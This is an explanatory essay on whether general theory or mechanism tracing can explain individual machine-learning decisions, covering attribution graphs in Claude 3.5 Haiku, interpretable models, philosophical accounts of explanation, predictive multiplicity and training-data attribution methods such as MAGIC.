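Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate, and they built the method and chose the prompts themselves. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They compared the influence that a graph assigns to one internal feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. The tests of individual graphs are fairly lenient, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and pick the range of layers where the change has the greatest effect. Some agreement is also guaranteed,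 because the method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

The frozen attention patterns cause some of the failures. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had determined that the option was correct. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of internal features. Other failures come from the error terms, which have no interpretation. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal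 to its source.

An engineer investigating one wrong output therefore can't count on getting an explanation. Engineers probably most want explanations for unusual inputs, and the replacement is likely to be least accurate on those because they differ most from its training data.

### What carries over to other prompts

The tracing takes a lot of work, so it matters whether the results apply to more than one prompt. The best example comes from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one route and works out the last digit along another. The second route includes an internal feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. (When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school, so its own account is no substitute for tracing.)

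Lindsey and colleagues found the same internal feature active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The mechanism they had found in a simple sum thus helped explain a date in a bibliography, which an attribution for the sum could not have done.

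Other mechanisms carry over less completely. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 internal features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that promotes the word "during" and tried 12 prompts that Haiku completes with that word. No single feature was active for all 12.

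#### Newer methods

Researchers outside Anthropic have taken up the approach. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by people at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a publicly available software library, which its developers have tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Some newer methods work without a replacement model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from the parts of the original model that directly promote the answer. For each attention head involved, they remove the contributions with the greatest effect, one by one, until the head no longer attends to the token in question. They treat the removed contributions as the causes and trace them back in the same way. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt,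 so the researchers could compare the model's mechanisms across many prompts.

Researchers tested two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the mechanisms fell into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. Several attention heads marked a name that came second as the second item in a pair. This couldn't work for a name that came first, so the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The same head copied the name to the end in both cases. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on the wording of the sentence instead.

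A single account of how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences would therefore combine two different routes as if they were one. Baehrens and colleagues found the same problem with summaries of feature importance, but here it concerns the inside of the model. A middle level of explanation may also be useful, since one mechanism can cover a group of similar prompts without covering the entire task.

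The method doesn't trace what led an MLP to produce a signal, and the share of signals that passed an interpretability test fell from 63 percent in GPT-2 Small to 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) pass credit back through both MLPs and attention in a single run, and test this on the same kind of sentence in models including GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind the best models of 2026, so there is little evidence about today's largest models.

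### Models simple enough to read

Rudin regards much of this effort as avoidable. In 2019, she argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read in full instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. The lender's original unit is such a model, because its whole policy is to double the debt, add the missed payments, and refuse if the total is above 2. The applicant at (1, 1) has a total of 3 and is refused. Anyone who knows the rule can work out every other applicant's result and every change that would reverse it.

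Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If a simple surrogate agrees with a lender's network on 90 percent of applicants, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision that the network didn't make. Kästner and Crook quote Rudin's complaint that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing", but they draw the opposite conclusion, that researchers should examine the model's internal workings.

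Rudin argues that readable models are often about as accurate as other models on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful entries such as age or income. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin and colleagues produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida.

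This shows that a complicated model can be unnecessary, but not that it always is. Both COMPAS and the rules were wrong about a third of the time, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect how hard reoffending is to predict from such records. Rudin also argues more generally that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. That seems plausible for noisy data, but it leaves the choice among those models unexplained. For example, the two units that refused Ann and Ben respectively were equally accurate and equally easy to read. Reading the lender's rule would tell Ann exactly why it refused her, but not why the lender chose that rule over the one that would have accepted her.

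Images and language are much harder for Rudin's camp. A single pixel means almost nothing, so short rules like those that work for loans don't help. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see, for example, that a bird's head resembles the head of a known species. These networks identified birds almost as accurately as ordinary ones. However, a deep network still calculates the resemblance, so the user learns which parts matched but not always why they counted as similar.

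No readable model writes or answers questions nearly as well as a large language model, so the practical choice for such tasks is between studying an opaque model and not using one. Rudin's proposal is much more convincing for loans, where the data are tabular. A lender who prefers an opaque network should at least have to show that it is more accurate. The two camps may eventually converge, since Kästner and Crook suggest that engineers could rebuild an opaque model as a transparent one once researchers understand its mechanisms.

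### What theory could give mechanism research

Simon and colleagues think that learning mechanics could put this research on firmer ground. They describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, and they list four assumptions that theorists could test:

- *Linear representation*: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity. The swap of Texas for California depends on this, because it subtracts one set of directions and adds another.
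- *Locality*: a mechanism occupies a limited part of the network.
- *Sparsity*: each internal feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Anthropic's replacement model has this assumption built in, through the penalty on active features.
- *Compositionality*: complicated computations consist of simpler ones that the network can combine.

A good theory would derive these properties from the training process and the data, and show when they don't hold. That would also help explain individual decisions. An engineer who knew that sparsity doesn't hold for a certain kind of input would know not to trust a sparse graph of how the model reached its answer.

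Simon and colleagues also want theorists to explain how mechanisms form, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do. Work on this has begun. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that help a model complete "Aunt" with "Sally" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Interpretability researchers discovered them and studied how they form during training, and theorists have since analysed that process mathematically. Findings about how networks do modular arithmetic have also prompted new theory.

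But the exchange is still at an early stage. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and Simon and colleagues list defining an internal feature among their open problems. They also leave open how far networks trained from different random seeds learn the same internal representations. Many studies find strong similarities, but the result depends on how researchers measure them. If the networks do learn similar representations, a mechanism found in one could help explain the decisions of another.

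A small result from Ameisen and colleagues suggests what a closer connection might look like. Suppose a single unit receives separate contributions from two numbers, adds them, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Could it detect every pair that sums to 5? Writing g(a, b) for its total before the threshold, we have

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The unit is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. So no unit of this kind can detect a sum in one step, whatever its weights, and a network built from such units needs something in between. This general fact explains why Haiku's replacement model has internal features for pairs of digits such as 6 and 9. Only tracing could reveal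 that one of them helped produce the year 1995.

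## Can a general law explain a particular outcome?

The proof that no single unit can detect a sum holds for a whole class of networks, while the tracing behind the answer "1995" concerned one model and one prompt. Philosophers of science have long asked whether general knowledge can explain a single event, and the answer depends on what an explanation is supposed to achieve. They mostly wrote about planets, infections and atoms, but their accounts also apply to the applicant at (1, 1), who was denied a loan after the lender's unit gave a score of 2.

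### Deducing the refusal

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) divided the premises into general laws and statements of particular fact. The prediction of an eclipse has this form, as does the calculation of Mars's position from Newton's laws.

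The refusal fits this pattern:

- *Law*: Every ReLU unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero.
- *Particular facts*: This unit has weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1. The applicant has d = 1 and m = 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.
- *Conclusion*: The score is 2, and the lender refuses the applicant.

For Hempel, this explains the refusal because anyone who knew the premises would have expected it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes well-known cases in which we can deduce something without explaining it. A flagpole's height and the sun's angle explain the length of the pole's shadow. The same laws let us deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a score of 2 and a debt of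 1 imply that missed payments are also at 1, but the score isn't why the applicant missed payments.

A deduction can also rest on an irrelevant fact. Table salt still dissolves in water after a witch touches it with a wand, so "all hexed salt dissolves" has no exceptions. Likewise, the lender refuses everyone at (1, 1) who applies on a Tuesday. The lender could deduce the refusal from that generalisation, although the day made no difference.

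### Likely and unlikely outcomes

Many laws give only probabilities. Hempel therefore added a second model, inductive-statistical explanation, in which the premises make the event highly probable instead of certain. Taking penicillin can explain a patient's recovery from a strep infection if the drug usually cures such infections, but not if fewer than half of treated patients recover. D. H. Mellor defended the demand for high probability in 1976, arguing that nobody has explained a smoker's cancer well if its probability remains below one half.

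Hempel's requirement that an explanation make its outcome highly probable is awkward for engineers, who usually ask about errors. A theory that predicts that networks of a certain kind get 92 percent of cases right could explain, in Hempel's sense, why one of them was right about a borrower. It couldn't explain an error, because an error had a probability of only 8 percent.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, dropped the demand. On this account, an explanation states which facts change the probability of the outcome, by how much, and which group the case belongs to. Suppose the lender's applicants fill both scales evenly:

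| Applicants | Share the lender refuses |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% |
| Debt up to 0.5 | 0% |
| Debt above 0.5, missed payments up to 0.5 | 25% |
| Both above 0.5 | 75% |

For Hempel, the last row might help explain a refusal, but the third row couldn't. For Salmon, low probabilities can explain as well as high ones, and the day of the week is irrelevant because it doesn't change any of them. But Salmon also requires groups that no further fact would split into parts with different probabilities. The rows with 25 or 75 percent don't meet this condition. The only division that does is the unit's own rule, by which the lender refuses applicants if and only if 2d + m is above 2. The unit involves no chance, so the percentages in the table reflect detail that we left out, and a complete statistical explanation has to state the rule.

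Statistics can't always identify that rule, either. If every applicant were at (0, 0) or (1, 1), debt and missed payments would predict refusal equally well, even if the unit ignored one of them. Salmon later proposed explaining an event by tracing the physical processes that lead to it, which is closer to the view that explanation requires finding the mechanism. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected that tracing doesn't separate relevant from irrelevant features. A billiard ball carries both its momentum and a chalk mark into a collision, but only the momentum affects where the balls go next.

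Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, kept the deduction but changed its conclusion from the event to the event's probability. In Railton's example, a law gives every uranium-238 nucleus the probability 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying within a time t, where λ is the decay rate. From this we can deduce the chance that a particular nucleus had of decaying, which is about one in 6 billion for one year. The explanation then ends with a "parenthetic addendum" that the nucleus did decay.

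In the loan case, the chance comes from training. One random seed gave the lender the unit that refuses Ann, and another gave it the unit that refuses Ben. Suppose a theory of training showed that each unit results from half of all seeds. A Railton-style explanation would be that Ann had a 50 percent chance of refusal and that the lender refused her. Railton's account doesn't fit perfectly, because it requires genuine physical chance and a seed fully determines the run. But Ann would learn that the choice between her and Ben was arbitrary.

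One could doubt that this explains Ann's refusal at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains the probability of a decay but not the decay itself. Someone who applied the same reasoning to training would say that theory explains only Ann's risk of refusal, which is the view that theory explains averages.

### Contrasts and interventions

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question has more parts than its wording reveals. It concerns an event, a set of alternatives to that event, and a standard for what counts as relevant, and the context supplies the last two. Räz's readings of the applicant's question follow the same idea. It matters here because the contrast can decide whether theory is any use:

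- *Why did the lender refuse Ann and not Ben?* Ann has more debt, and this unit counts debt double. No theory of training is necessary.
- *Why did this network refuse Ann when one from another seed would have accepted her?* Her application is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The answer has to concern the training run, and a theory of how starting weights affect final ones would help.

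James Woodward's interventionist account focuses on what would happen if someone changed the causes. An explanation needs a generalisation that continues to hold under at least some such changes, but it need not be a universal law. The lender's rule qualifies because it still holds when the applicant's debt is halved, which reverses the decision. Changing the day of the application doesn't affect the decision, so the day is not part of the explanation. The account also rules out explaining the applicant's payment record by deducing it from the score, because a clerk who overwrote the score would not change the record.

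On Woodward's account, a correct counterfactual explanation already explains the refusal, if modestly. A broader generalisation can explain more by letting us answer more what-if questions. The lender's rule covers changes to the applicant, while the law for ReLU units also covers changes to the weights.

### Is the law idle?

The general law for ReLU units is equally true of the applicants whom the lender accepted, so it doesn't distinguish this applicant from them. We can derive the applicant's score if we add the weights and the input, but then the weights and the input seem to explain the score, and the law seems to add nothing.

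The law isn't literally idle, because without it nobody would know how to combine three numbers and two inputs into a score. Newton's laws aren't idle either, though they contain nothing specific to Mars. But with Newton's laws, a short list of masses, positions and velocities is enough to predict where Mars will be on any night for years to come. Applying the law for ReLU units requires every weight in the network, which may mean a billion particular facts. The dilemma is therefore mild for the lender's unit but severe for a large network, where almost all the information is in those particular facts. Path kernels don't avoid the dilemma, since computing them requires the weights from every stage of training.

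Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the extreme case. Every network has what they call a "straightforward explanation" of each output, which is simply a record of the whole computation. If the network f turns the input x into the output y, this trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. For the refused applicant it has five steps:

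2 × 1 = 2, 1 × 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 − 1 = 2, max(0, 2) = 2

A language model with a billion parameters needs roughly 2 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Someone who checked one per second without a break would need about 63 years to check a single token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that traces, the step-by-step records of a computation, are always available but typically not good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. They connect understanding with compression, meaning a shorter description that lets someone reproduce or predict the observations. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

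Besides being long, a trace doesn't show which other cases would have ended the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container. Even if someone could follow each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, the record would leave out that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, the five steps above prove that this applicant scores 2, but they leave out that the lender would have refused anyone for whom 2d + m is above 2.

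A general law can help explain a particular decision by showing which details don't matter, and this is the best reply to the charge that such laws add nothing to the explanation. In an ordinary network, for example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, never changes the output. A layer of 10 units therefore has more than 3.6 million arrangements that give every applicant the same result. A trace lists the units in one of these orders without showing that the order is irrelevant, but anyone who knows the general fact can ignore it.

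Another reply is that general laws explain particular outcomes by unifying them. On Philip Kitcher's account, science explains by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, and the patterns must be strict about what they allow. "The network computed this from its weights" covers every decision by every network, but it's hardly strict, since it would fit any output. A better pattern is that networks often rely on the background of a picture when the background correlates with the label in the training data. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* discusses a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, because the wolves in its training photos generally stood in snow. To explain why it would call a husky in snow a wolf, an engineer needs the general pattern and that fact about the photos, not the values of the weights.

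That pattern is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, so an engineer would still have to check that a particular classifier follows it. Ribeiro and colleagues had also chosen the photos to produce the fault. Even so, the example shows that general knowledge can help explain one output if it can take into account the fact that mattered.

### Do the standard accounts apply to networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, count a deduction as an explanation even if it is unreadable. They argue that four established accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do elsewhere in science: Hempel's two models, Salmon's causal account, and a newer account based on mechanisms. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four levels of breast density. To explain one classification under Hempel's deductive model, they would list all the weights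 and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class.

They defend this with their indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation doesn't make the event any less explainable. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred laws that together imply that law. The result is still a deduction, though it may be much harder to follow. In their view, people lose understanding when a network is complex, and researchers should recover it through interpretation, which turns an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

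In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If "explanation" means a true description that someone could give, Páez thinks the thesis is false for several reasons.

The first objection is that a trained model isn't a law. Hempel's example of a generalisation that explains nothing is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. He also denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law, and a model's weights are such a list. As Páez puts it, "There is nothing general in a trained ML model." This is a good objection to the way Erasmus and colleagues set out their deduction, since they put the weights among the law-like premises. But they could treat the weights as particular facts, as in the loan deduction above, and use the general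 law for ReLU units instead. That law would then be little more than a definition of the unit.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify the description, because many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. This argument is much less convincing. It applies to someone who has to infer the weights from outside, such as a refused applicant, but the lender can read them from a file. A further objection is that nobody can interpret the weights in terms of the original inputs. That objection concerns understanding, which Erasmus and colleagues already concede.

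On the other accounts, Páez is partly right. Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's statistical model to explain the mammogram network's accuracy from its training, although Hempel designed the model for single events. Applying it to one picture doesn't help much, because knowing that a reliable cat detector usually recognises cats doesn't reveal how it recognised this one. Páez rejects the causal accounts because a network passes on numbers rather than physical quantities such as momentum. But switching off a unit can change the output, and Woodward's account requires no more than that. Páez agrees that a counterfactual account would suit networks better. Erasmus and colleagues avoid Woodward's version because it makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on how deep or satisfying it is.

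Much of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Neither side thinks a list of weights would help a refused applicant. Páez would rather ask whether people understand a system, and judges this by what they can do, such as predict what would happen if an input changed. That test is more useful to the applicant, and someone could recite the entire trace without being able to make such predictions.

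### Explanations that are simpler than the model

If a complete description is useless to most people, they need a simpler one, which will usually be false in places. Zerilli argues that such inaccuracies are often acceptable when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, the two or three considerations that persuaded most councillors are more useful than scans of their brains. Zerilli would hold machines that take over such decisions to roughly the same standard. Their explanations should be brief and predict what the machines do at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what people do.

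The snow explanation meets this standard because it is short, predicts further mistakes, and is enough to justify rejecting the classification. Zerilli accepts that some cases need more. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, apparently because hospitals treated them more aggressively. No description of the model's calculations would reveal that reason.

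However, a rule can predict most decisions without showing what would change a particular one. Suppose the lender tells applicants, "We refuse people whose debt is above 0.75." If applicants are spread evenly across both scales, this rule matches the unit's decision in 87.5 percent of cases, including the refusal at (1, 1). But if the applicant at (1, 1) cut their debt to 0.75, they would score 1.5 and be refused again, because missed payments also count. The rule is accurate enough to show that the lender penalises debt, but following it would not get this applicant approved.

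Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to the charge that explanations from surrogate models, such as LIME's, are mere rationalisations. Critics point out that a surrogate computes something quite different from the original model and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely use idealised models and can learn a great deal from them, even though these models misrepresent their targets. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. So a surrogate doesn't have to match the network perfectly, or work in the same way, to help someone understand it.

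This answers the claim that a false explanation can never be a good one, but it doesn't establish that any particular surrogate is good. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and can avoid using it there. People who receive a simplified explanation of a loan decision rarely know when it fails. LIME's surrogate comes without such a limit, though general theory can sometimes supply one for other explanations. For example, the exact linear formula of a ReLU network holds until a unit switches on or off.

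## How well can theory predict one model's output?

Hempel held that anyone who can explain an event could have predicted it from the same premises. This suggests testing the view that a decision follows from theory plus the details of the case by checking whether theory can predict the decision. Path kernels can only match a score that the lender's network has already produced, which is a weak test. It is much harder to predict what a network will do before anyone trains it, or what it would have done with different training data.

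### Equally accurate models, different decisions

The units that refused Ann and Ben had the same average error but disagreed about both of them. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often this can happen with real records. They used eight datasets about people in the American justice system, most of which record new arrests. For each dataset they found the most accurate linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. They then searched all the linear models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, and calculated two figures:

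- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if one of these competing models replaced the original.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives the opposite prediction.

On the COMPAS records of new arrests, the discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity was 44 percent. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. Ambiguity could also differ between groups. On a second COMPAS dataset, which covers violent crime, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9 percent of African Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

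Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If they give opposite yes-or-no predictions for the same person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The best model for the COMPAS arrests was wrong about 32.7 percent of the people it was fitted to, so the limit allows a competitor to disagree with it on as many as 66 percent of them. If it had been wrong about only 1 percent, no competitor could have disagreed with it on more than 3 percent.

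These are worst-case figures, because Marx and colleagues searched for the models that disagreed most. When they compared only 1,100 models from a standard fitting program, ambiguity on the COMPAS arrests fell from 44 to 10 percent. A lender would train one network, with whatever random seed the software used, rather than search for models that disagree.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, studied the effect of the random seed alone by training the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. On average, the networks classified 94.42 percent of the test photos correctly. The estimated standard deviation of their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photos was only 0.033 percentage points. Results on single photos could be far less predictable. For example, 36.2 percent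 of the networks classified one photo correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly.

The mistakes were also almost independent of one another. If they were completely independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97 percent of the networks would get both of those difficult photos right, and 21.83 percent did. There were no generally good seeds. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test photos beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

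This case supports the first view about as strongly as any could. A theory that predicted the accuracy would be right for practically every seed, yet the answer for a minority of photos would still be close to a coin flip. Earlier studies that Jordan cites found that two networks with different seeds disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, which here would mean about one photo in 18. A refused applicant would want to know whether their own result depended on the seed in this way.

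Even the averages are less stable when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on the larger ImageNet collection and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photos, but 0.257 points on sketches. A lender whose new applicants differ from its past borrowers might have the same problem.

### What the seed makes unpredictable

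Suppose the lender trains 100 networks that differ only in their seeds, and 70 of them refuse a certain applicant. Count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. If we have to predict the next network's decision with one number, and squared error measures how wrong we are, the best number is 0.7. Its average error is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Predicting a certain refusal would give an average error of 0.3. Without information about the seed, nobody can get below 0.21.

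Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the general rule as

E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the output of a network trained with a random seed, p is the prediction, and E is the average over seeds. The first term is the reducible error, which a better theory could reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every prediction method. For a prediction that the model will certainly refuse, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.21.

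The 0.7 may tell the applicant something about their case as well as about the lender's procedure. Jordan describes a property called class-wise calibration, which other researchers discovered in 2021. Of the photos that 30 to 40 percent of the networks label as cats, about 30 to 40 percent really are cats. If the lender's networks had this property, about 70 percent of the applicants whom 70 percent of the networks refuse would go on to default. A network picked at random would be wrong about such an applicant with probability

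0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Two networks picked at random would disagree with exactly the same probability as a single network would err, which is why disagreement and error rates tend to match. An applicant could reasonably argue that 0.7 summarizes the lender's evidence more fairly than a flat refusal.

However, this error is irreducible only for someone who doesn't know the seed. A lender that recorded the seed can repeat the run and get the same decision every time. This predicts the decision perfectly, but it uses no theory beyond the program itself. Predicting the result without carrying out the run would be more interesting.

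### Influence functions

Statisticians have long had a tool for this, at least for small changes to the data. Give each training example a weight, where 1 means that it counts normally and 0 means that it is absent. The influence of an example is the rate at which the model's output changes as that weight rises slightly above 1. For any other set of weights w, the predicted output is

f(w) ≈ f(all weights 1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) × influenceᵢ

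Suppose a lender gives every applicant the same risk score, the share of past borrowers who defaulted. Four of its ten past borrowers defaulted, so the score is 0.4. Increasing one defaulter's weight raises the score at a rate of (1 − 0.4)/10 = 0.06 per unit of weight, so removing that defaulter should lower the score by 0.06.

| Defaulters removed | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
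| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0 |

The prediction is good for one borrower and poor for four, because it follows a straight line while the true score follows a curve.

For simple models such as linear regression, a formula gives the influence of each training example on the output. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers approximated the influences, and the resulting predictions usually matched actual retraining only weakly. This was partly because training is random, and most methods tried to predict how a newly trained network would behave on average, whereas someone asking about a decision usually has one existing network in mind. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of chance, an approach they call single-model data attribution. This reduces the irreducible error to zero, and the task becomes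 predicting what this particular network would have done if its training data had been different.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

The MAGIC method calculates the influence of training examples on the network's output exactly. It trains the network, then works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it calculates how the examples used there affected the final output and how much that output depended on the state of the network before the step.

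Take a model with a single number θ that starts at 0. It trains on record A, which has a target of 1, and then on record B, which has a target of 0. With squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises θ to 0.2 and the second lowers it to 0.16. Working backwards:

1. The step on B lowered θ by 0.04, so B's influence is −0.04. That step also kept 80 percent of whatever value θ had before it.
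2. The step on A raised θ by 0.2, and 80 percent of that survived the step on B, so A's influence is 0.16.

The prediction is correct if we remove only B (0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2) or only A (0). If we remove both, the prediction is 0.04 but the true value is 0, because B only offsets part of A's effect, so removing B changes nothing once A is gone.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained the network with the same seed, and measured its loss on a test example. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the measured losses and MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

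The Gemma result covers only the data used to fine-tune the model, or adjust it after its main training, and not the much larger body of text used before that. The correlations also fall as more data is removed, as they did for the crude lender. And the test concerns the loss, which changes gradually, while an applicant would want to know whether removing some records would have taken their score below the limit. A method can rank the effects of many removals very well and still be slightly wrong about which ones reverse a decision.

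#### When training is not smooth

MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the influences only slightly. Many standard training methods don't meet this condition. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between two networks as changing the seed, although the result depended on how long training lasted. When training is that sensitive, a straight-line formula is unlikely to predict what happens when the lender deletes a record.

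Even in a well-behaved run, a slope can miss an abrupt change. The lender's model described earlier predicted repayment from debt using two past borrowers and gave a new applicant a score of 0.6. That model can fit both records exactly, so if training lasts long enough, halving the defaulter's weight doesn't change the score, and the defaulter's influence is zero. But deleting the defaulter raises the score to 1.

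Ilyas and Engstrom say that engineers can often find a smooth version of a training procedure, though this may take work. It is simpler to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps. So a lender wanting to answer such questions would probably have to plan for them before training its network.

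#### The cost per case

MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation for each test case as training the network once. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and older methods were 20 to 100 times slower for a single case. But the older methods can reuse most of their computation for the next case and MAGIC can't, so explaining 1,000 refusals with it would take as much computation as training the network 3,000 to 5,000 times.

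In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by sharing backward passes between cases. One pass can measure the influences on any weighted sum of outputs, such as Ann's loss plus twice Ben's. They estimate the influences for every case from a modest number of well-chosen sums, with an extra forward calculation for each. They offer two ways to choose the sums. MAGE minimizes the total error in the full table of influences, so cases with large influences count more. SPELL gives all cases equal weight and predicts the results of retraining better.

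They tried this on 500 test cases for an image classifier and 500 for a small language model fine-tuned on simple stories. These are the correlations with actual retraining when 1 percent of the data was missing:

| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes that the full calculation uses, SPELL achieves less than two-fifths of the correlation. It outperformed the other low-compute methods and may be good enough for surveying many cases. For one disputed refusal, the full calculation still looks like the better choice.

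MAGIC is the best evidence so far that someone can predict changes in one network's output without retraining it. It is weaker evidence for general theory, because the only general principle it uses is the chain rule of calculus, and everything else comes from a complete record of one training run.

### Predicting images from the training data

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, come much closer to realizing the second view. Given a set of training images and some random noise, their theory predicts the image that a network trained on those images will generate from that noise.

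A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, its network learns to estimate the clean originals from images with noise added. Kamb and Ganguli mainly use a version that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise is the input and the finished image is the output.

A network that did this task perfectly would be useless, because it could only copy its training images. To see why, take a training set of two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1). If the pixel currently has the value x and the remaining noise has variance σ², the estimate of the clean pixel with the lowest expected squared error is

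tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.2 the estimate is 0.20 when σ² is 1, and 0.96 when σ² is 0.1. As the noise falls, a slight lean towards white becomes near certainty, and the pixel turns white. With larger images, the same feedback pulls the whole picture towards a single training image.

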